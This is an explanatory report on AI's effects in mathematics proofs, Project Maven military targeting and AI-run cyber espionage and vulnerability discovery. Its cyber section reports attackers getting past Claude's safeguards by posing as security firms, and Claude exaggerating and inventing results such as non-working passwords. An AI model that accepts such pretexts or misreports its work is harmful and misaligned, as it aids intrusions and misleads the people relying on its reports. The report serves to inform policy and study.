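The Ghys conjecture concerns chaotic systems called Anosov systems. In such a system, a rule moves every point, stretching space in some directions and squeezing it in others, so points that start close together soon end up far apart. In 1995 the French mathematician Étienne Ghys conjectured that if the space and the rule are both described by well-behaved functions of complex numbers, the system is equivalent to a simple algebraic one. He proved this for spaces of two complex dimensions.

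Jiesong Zhang, a member of the Chinese team, extended the result. *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms* (Zhang, 2026) proves the conjecture for every system that either stretches or squeezes in just one complex dimension. This includes every three-dimensional system, because at least one dimension must stretch and at least one must squeeze, which always splits the three into one and two. The full conjecture for higher dimensions and the version for real numbers remain open, as Sheng (2026) mentions in *中国科研团队依托国产大模型 攻克三维Ghys猜想世界级数学难题*.

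People did more of the work here than in the American cases. Xu Disheng, a professor at Great Bay University in southern China, had long wanted to prove the conjecture, and at the beginning of 2026 he started working with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on training its model. According to Zhu's (2026) newspaper account, *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题*, the model first produced a 400-page report. Xu and Zhang, who had followed the problem since starting a doctorate, picked out the promising ideas and sent the model back to develop them. After seven rounds, its map of the problem had grown from 15 linked questions to 389, and its output had passed a thousand pages. Two groups at Peking University then translated the paper's four main theorems into Lean in about five days, using up to 100 AI agents at once, and published the 550,000 lines of code.

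AI thus saved two specialists a lot of work but did not replace their judgement about which approaches were worth pursuing. Alpöge also guided Claude, so the cases differ only in degree. Some American results needed much less expertise from the user. Anthropic's account of an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), describes how an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model.

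The Chinese announcement came 88 days after the Jacobian counterexample, which suggests that China is only months behind in first reaching the capability. The gap in volume is much wider. In the week before Xu's team announced one proof, OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. A country can reach a capability soon after the leader does, even while the leader uses it hundreds of times as much, and producing a large body of new knowledge depends on that volume of use.

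Olympiad scores make the United States and China look closer than research does. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42, the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 a year earlier. RedNote's model was the lightest of three in its family, and the company promised to release it as an open-weight model. A small model that anyone may soon run has matched last year's leaders, which is strong evidence that methods spread. But Olympiad problems have known answers and are written for teenagers to solve in a few hours. A perfect score is also the maximum, so it cannot show how far ahead a better model would be.

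### A gap between countries or between companies?

An American university mathematician without access to an AI company's internal model is in much the same position as one in France or Nigeria. The best evidence comes from First Proof, a test in which mathematicians posted ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models had proved two of the ten in the organisers' own trials. Amateurs and professionals then proved one more by linking several models together to catch each other's mistakes. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight.

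One likely reason is that the companies used better models than they had released, though they may also have used more computing or more expert help. The gap was between the companies and the public groups rather than between nations, because the public groups could include Americans and still solved only three. That gap was not absolute, since METR lists a problem in number theory and combinatorics that Liam Price resolved with GPT-5.4 Pro, a model sold to the public.

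The gap could still become a national one, because nearly all of the companies are American and a government has more power over companies on its own territory. So far, however, the companies have published their main results in mathematics. Each theorem is a small winner-take-all race in that only the first proof gets the credit, but everyone else can read the proof the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample on X on a Sunday afternoon, and that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. The race for theorems is ordinary competition between companies, with some national prestige attached. The Chinese reports emphasize that the model was Chinese as much as they emphasize that the theorem was new.

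Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's October release. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to be worth adopting. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. Anyone can read freely published proofs, but the benefits would then go mainly to countries with enough mathematicians to understand and build on them, or with AI that can do it for them.

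### What mathematicians asked for

OpenAI approached several leading mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September.

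AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If they continue, the group wants them to publish significant results as soon as possible, in archives that no AI company controls. It also wants them to fund conferences and other work that helps people understand the proofs, by giving money to existing non-profit bodies that would decide how to spend it.

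Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the advice, summarises the group as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, describes the aim as preventing a hierarchy in world science. Equal access would help a weaker country much more than free publication does, because its mathematicians could choose the problems. It would also be costly for the companies, which compete partly by holding back their best models until they are ready to sell them.

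Anyone with the Lean code can confirm a theorem without trusting the company that produced it, but nobody outside the company can confirm how much a person helped, what the computing cost or how many attempts failed. AGMAI therefore asked the companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of problems of similar difficulty that the model had tried and failed to solve. This last number would remove most of the uncertainty in Binder's costs.

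A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics, a separate group, condemned the release as "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship (AHM, 2026). It also complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson mocked that complaint by imagining someone making it to Ramanujan, but he agreed that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better. According to Yicai Global, 25 Fields medallists had already objected that companies treat mathematical problems as benchmarks, to the detriment of mathematics.

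### Findings that companies hold back

A method for breaking widely used encryption is also a mathematical result, but it is worth most to whoever keeps it secret. Much of the encryption that protects banks, messages and government networks relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An AI that can resolve famous conjectures might find a fast way to solve one of them.

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted any further work done by a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic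 and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Access here is almost the reverse of what it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Two American companies know the details, their government knows at least that the weaknesses exist, and other countries have to guess. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings are, but if they are serious, this is a true national gap in knowledge. It is also a relative one, since any advantage to American spies would last only until others found the same weakness or replaced the code. The United States also has a strong reason to get vulnerable codes replaced, because its own banks and agencies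 use many of the same codes as everyone else.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied that disclosure should be careful but research should not slow down, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The Chinese proof of the Ghys conjecture supports this, because it came only months after the first American results of its kind. A delay of months may still help defenders who need time to replace a broken code, but it would be a poor basis for a lasting advantage. A pause in research would also hold back the work needed to design the replacements.

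### Why mathematics may be a special case

In August 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, looked for faster progress in several fields. It found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though this was hard to measure. It found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making a program or algorithm do the same job with less computing. The optimisation result matters for the argument that AI will soon speed up AI research, because better algorithms are a large part of what AI researchers produce.

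METR tracked seven long-running records. One is the number of operations needed to multiply two large tables of numbers, a calculation central to AI. Mathematicians have proved that for *n*-by-*n* tables, this number grows roughly as *n* to a power no higher than 2.3713. They lowered that limit from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990, but improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Humans proved every improvement. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not risen recently. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as scheduling, became 13 per cent faster in one annual release and 0.6 per cent faster in the latest.

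AI set some records. The company Hiverge used it to cut the time needed to train a small image-recognition model by about 23 per cent, from 2.59 seconds to about two. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, METR counted five AI contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The rate of improvement did not clearly increase in either case.

This fits poorly with a common explanation of AI's success in mathematics, that AI does well wherever a computer can easily check the answer, because timing a program is even easier than checking a proof. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for optimisation, or that the work may be harder for current models. What counts as progress may also differ. A mathematician can choose among thousands of open problems and solve whichever turns out to be easiest, while someone working on optimisation has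 to beat one record that many people have already improved.

METR's other explanation is secrecy. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models gains more by using it than by publishing it. Google DeepMind did disclose that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and OpenAI reported that one of its models had helped make text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. These gains are useful but do not amount to runaway improvement, though the companies may have larger ones they have not announced. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps users develop frontier language models, so the public record may understate what an unrestricted version can do.

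The finding is also from August, and METR's evidence on mathematics shows how quickly such findings can become outdated. Across five well-known lists of open problems, METR found only three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were both still open at that point.

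## Project Maven: fewer people for military intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysis is a harder test than mathematics of whether AI can replace trained people, because a computer can check a proof but cannot confirm that a blurred shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. Mistakes in this work can also kill people. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It searches images and other data for possible military targets and presents them to people, who decide what to attack.

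### From sensor data to a target list

Armed forces collect far more imagery than anyone can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Maven puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The American command for the Middle East was using 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, then search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If someone selects the object as a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. A person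 orders the attack, and the same screen shows the result.

Palantir later added language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. The models answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. GZERO Media (2026) reports, based on an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, that the models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

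Much of the saving comes from connecting databases. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting instantly, they could work up to 33 times faster according to the bottleneck formula, even if AI analysed no images. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

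### From Somalia to NATO

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that special forces in Somalia received the first version that year, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human observers had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested, and Palantir's software became the main platform.

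The 18th Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice, began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find possible targets for the Ukrainians, sending them 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), an announcement by the alliance's technology agency. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users in the American forces rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Much of that growth came during the war with Iran, in which Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Such wide use does not show that the military needs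 fewer people for intelligence analysis.

### Where "20 instead of 2,000" comes from

The usual evidence that military intelligence analysis needs fewer people with Project Maven is two sentences in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps had shown it could "match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom", the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

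The task was time-critical targeting, which means attacking targets that appear at short notice and may soon move. The corps did this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell did it in a war. Probasco does not define "performance" or give a number of targets, a time or an error rate for either group, and cites no source for the figure of 2,000. The study is about how soldiers and companies developed the software together and was not meant to measure productivity.

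The 2,000 figure probably counts the staff of a whole air operations centre, not just its targeting cell. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the 2003 invasion, describes the cell as a "25-person team". The centre had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), an official collection of statistics. It ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 flights in 30 days, including refuelling, transport and leaflet drops. Comparing the two targeting cells gives 20 people against 25, a reduction of a fifth.

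That ratio is not reliable either. The 25 people in the 2003 cell, at an air base on the Arabian Peninsula, depended on colleagues elsewhere in the centre, and the 20 in the exercises also depended on people outside their cell. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Other people operated the satellites and labelled the training images. Nobody has published a count that includes everyone needed for the task in both cases, which a fair comparison would require.

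The workloads are also hard to compare. In 30 days the Americans and their allies flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other moving or urgent ones, or about 28 a day in total. Probasco gives no daily figure for the exercises, and a team that keeps up for a few hours may not manage it for a month. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI either, because the 2003 cell already used targeting software, and twenty years of improvements in networks and satellites would have saved some labour anyway.

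The claim has become less precise as it has been repeated. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that 20 soldiers manage "the same workload" as more than 2,000 staff. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) reports that 20 to 50 soldiers do what used to take hundreds or even thousands.

Other measurements show very different gains. The corps cut the time to pass a target from one unit to another from 743 minutes to less than one, Army Times reports. But the 743-minute attempt, against an inflatable tank in 2020, already used an algorithm to find the target, so the improvement came from other parts of the process. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses American satellite imagery, analysts looked through 40 per cent more images in a year with Maven's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding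 Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. If the number of analysts stayed the same, AI had to take over only about 29 per cent of their work to produce that increase.

The NGA's figure describes routine work by a large organisation, so it is a better guide than an exercise to how far AI now replaces analysts. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), by the agency's former director for analysis, Shelby Pierson, also fits this figure, reporting that American intelligence organisations still examine imagery mainly by hand. Pierson blames institutions more than technology. Secrecy rules keep developers from the data they need, approval procedures prevent necessary model updates, and analysts who are personally responsible for a judgement prefer to check everything themselves.

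### Accuracy and judgement

In tests made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent, so Maven made errors two and a half times as often. Its training pictures came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, mentions that it had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. These results are old for AI, and today's models are probably better. But the military has published no newer comparison with human analysts, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

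A system that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful if it searches a thousand times as many images and people check what it finds. Checking then becomes the bottleneck, and the army wants a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to attack a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. One officer told Manson about accepting the algorithm's findings in quick succession.

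Critics argue that human approval means little at that speed. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information or time to challenge the system's recommendation.

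Correctly detecting a vehicle can still lead to a bad decision, because the decision to attack depends on who is inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. American forces attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home, but the military rejected his claim.

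Shabibi also finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and sees no evidence that the system reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, since more strikes would also raise civilian harm. The military keeps secret which strikes used the system, so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect from the effect of more strikes.

CSIS writes that the more than 1,000 targets attacked on the first day of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before Maven. Yet the Air Force's statistics for 2003 add up to almost 20,000 aim points struck in 30 days, or about 660 a day. One target can have several aim points, and most of these aim points were struck to support ground troops or were in areas that pilots searched themselves. The tenfold increase may be true of targets that analysts prepare in advance, but it is not true of bombing as a whole.

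The 13,000 targets in Iran come to about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 a day that Maven can reportedly process. This suggests that something other than finding targets, such as the supply of weapons, limited the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference Harper covered that the military still has to work out whether its supply chains could sustain such a pace for months or years.

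The military replies that Maven supports judgement and does not replace it. A Pentagon directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said in 2025 that telling combatants from others takes several layers of data, and he stressed the training of analysts (Defense One, 2025). The agency has set formal criteria for evaluating models (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*) and labels intelligence that no person has touched as "machine-generated" (Freedberg, 2025). Probasco found that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which is some evidence that users do not accept every output.

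Supporters add that people also make terrible mistakes without AI. An American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and a member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but it is right to compare Maven's errors with those people make without it. That would require error rates for similar strikes with and without Maven, which the Pentagon has not released.

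### What another country can buy

NATO's purchase shows that an ally can get the software quickly. Nine member countries were already using Maven before the deal, an alliance representative told Janes (2025). A country outside NATO can buy some of the same abilities separately. Maxar sells automatic detection and counting of aircraft, ships and vehicles, and the NGA is a customer, according to Maxar (2025). Such a country can also buy images. The NGA's shared library for developers holds 1.4 million images (NGA, 2025), from companies that include Finland's ICEYE.

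Learning to use the software well takes longer than buying it. A year after the purchase, the deputy commander of one of NATO's three joint force commands said the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). NATO has had to train its staff and assign its own programmers and data engineers to work with Palantir's.

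Data is harder to buy than software. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the Americans narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Pierson explains that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while an attack may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. The labels go out of date as the enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. The United States also has satellites that few countries could afford. Its spy-satellite agency has added more than 200 in the last several years (NRO, 2026).

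Maven is most useful to a country with more images than its analysts can examine, and the United States has the largest surplus. A small state whose analysts already look at every image they receive would gain little from faster searching. It would gain more from extra images, and then from software to search them. Ukraine benefited without owning the system because the Americans sent it targets. This gave Ukraine a capacity it could not have built during the war, but the Americans decided what to pass on and kept the locations slightly imprecise.

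Buyers also depend on their suppliers, and the American government can restrict foreigners' access to American models. Even the Pentagon ran into this dependence in 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. A senior official admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using another model on its classified networks. A small state would have less money and fewer engineers for such a change.

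Of the cases so far, Maven comes closest to an arms race. Manson describes China as the adversary American officials had most in mind, and General Chris Donahue, a former commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, told her that "your adversaries are going to choose for you", which is the reasoning of the security dilemma. Kraus reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control. Military AI is clearly no longer a negligible expense, although this figure is not comparable with the $5 billion of AI research that Scharre counted for 2020. Wallace's test also requires the rival to respond in turn. Pierson writes that China and other rivals are building AI into their own command systems, but relies on American reports. None of this evidence shows how well the Chinese systems work or whether Maven prompted them.

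## Cyber operations run largely by AI

Maven finds targets for people to attack. In a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, AI carried out most of the attack on targets that people had chosen. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

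### Who did what in the 2025 campaign

The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to security tools that anyone can download. One part of the system split each attack into small tasks and handed them to other copies of Claude, which worked on several targets at once. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
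|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Surveying networks | Nearly everything | Gave the initial instruction |
| Breaking in | Found and tested weaknesses (1 to 4 hours) | Approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected and tried out passwords | Approved access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched it and sorted it by value (2 to 6 hours) | Decided what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
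| Keeping records | Everything | Nothing |

In the two stages that Anthropic timed, AI worked for roughly 20 to 30 minutes for each minute a person worked. If people really did 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the bottleneck formula implies that the same operators could run at most five to ten times as many attacks as by hand.

The operators probably gained less than that, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

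When the report appeared, outside security researchers complained that it gave them nothing to check. Anthropic did not name the victims, explain why it blames China, or include technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other companies search their own networks. It also did not show how it arrived at 80 to 90 per cent. The company could see only what passed through Claude, so it would have missed any work the group did by hand or with other software, and the true share may be lower. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Claude to defenders and argues in the report that they need it. But the report is also unflattering to the company, because the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

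If the attribution is right, a Chinese group automated its spying with an American model, so it did not need a Chinese frontier model. But the group depended on Anthropic, which could watch it work and closed its accounts over the following ten days. The spying may have continued anyway, because the group seems to have given other teams its access to some of the networks.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

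Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and at first let only selected organisations use it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from looking around to taking over the whole network, that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

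The test network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given it a way in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in three of ten. The later version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

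AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Even at a doubling time of 4.7 months, a country six months ahead can automate tasks 2.4 times as long as its follower can. The estimates for the two models are rough because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them.

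Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in a program, and the other is building an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. Epoch AI calculates from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, that the version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though the lead could be from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

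The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free AI use to find them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched.

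### Many more flaws, few more known attacks

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* shows that the number of reported flaws rose sharply in 2026. The last two columns of the table give the part-year counts as annual rates and the share credited to AI in the records.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
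| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 15 that AI researchers reported in cURL, 12 had the lowest severity rating. AI was credited with a small share of the flaws at Microsoft and Firefox, perhaps because people found most of them without AI, or because they used AI without saying so. Companies may also have spent more on every kind of search because they feared what AI would find.

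The security company VulnCheck, which METR quotes, counted 45 per cent more reported security flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers were known to have used. The ratio of used to reported flaws therefore fell by about a quarter.

This suggests that defenders gained more from AI than attackers did, at least at first. It is weak evidence, though, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, so it includes conspicuous break-ins sooner than careful espionage.

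### The same bug with a much smaller model

One of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview was in FreeBSD, a free operating system. AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, gave the relevant code to eight other models, and all of them detected the flaw. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that one of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (trained numbers) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. A model that size needs no data centre, so if it were enough for serious work, restricting access to frontier models would achieve little.

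*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that AISLE told the models which code to examine and hinted at what was wrong with it. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* adds that the models caught the real flaw in all 18 trials but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18. At that rate, searching 10,000 sound pieces of code would produce more than 6,000 false alarms that somebody would have to check.

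AISLE then built a program that runs small models over an entire codebase without such hints. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, and that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some new ones it found. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws found by his company and three found by Anthropic in the same release cycle.

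AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim, but its public finds show that a good search system can make up for much of the difference between models. None of this shows that small models can build exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest. Building exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. So a country without a frontier model can already do much of the searching, but has to do more of the work of confirming flaws itself.

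### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 two newly discovered flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, tested the whole process of finding and fixing flaws under pressure. They were in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites, and either could let a stranger run commands on somebody else's server under the right conditions.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix risked breaking other software, and the small security team could not agree on one.

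For two years nobody had found a way to use the flaw, until AI-assisted research produced one. The security firm Calif began an audit under an OpenAI programme on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and another company, Wiz, reported it 13 days later.

The repair took much longer. The foundation released it on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and a day earlier than planned because information had leaked. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of the attack and that the company Chainguard released software containing the fix too soon. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

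OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the PHP2Shell flaws before attackers did, reported on the day of the release by Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, may not be quite true. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws from 17 October, four days before the fix, and Arghire (2026) gives the same date in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks that some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Either way, they benefited from the same surge in discoveries as the defenders, but no public evidence shows how much AI they used.

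Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks shut down services. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempted attacks. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Dozens of experts said the same a day later, adding that most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

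GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to observe attackers, recorded about 209,000 attempts in the week after the release (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Two succeeded, both from one address and against servers GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

The danger was real, even though the flaws were difficult to exploit and the largest web hosts had received the fix in advance. The next flaw may be easier to exploit, and many servers remain exposed. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix, partly because the foundation no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related flaw had reopened a similar route into servers.

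The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but people still make every decision and work on every repair.

### Why being ahead matters more than in science

The value of a cyber capability, in attack or defence, depends on what the other side can do. A spy agency gains almost nothing by finding a flaw a week after the defender has repaired it, whereas a drug discovered five years late still cures patients. An unchanged network that kept out every attacker in 2025 may let one in a year later because attackers have improved.

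A simple model shows how this works. Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same program independently. The attacker finds a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* times a year and the defender at a rate of *d*, after which the defender needs *T* years to repair it. The chance that the attacker finds the flaw while it is still open is

1 − *d*/(*a* + *d*) × e^(−*aT*)

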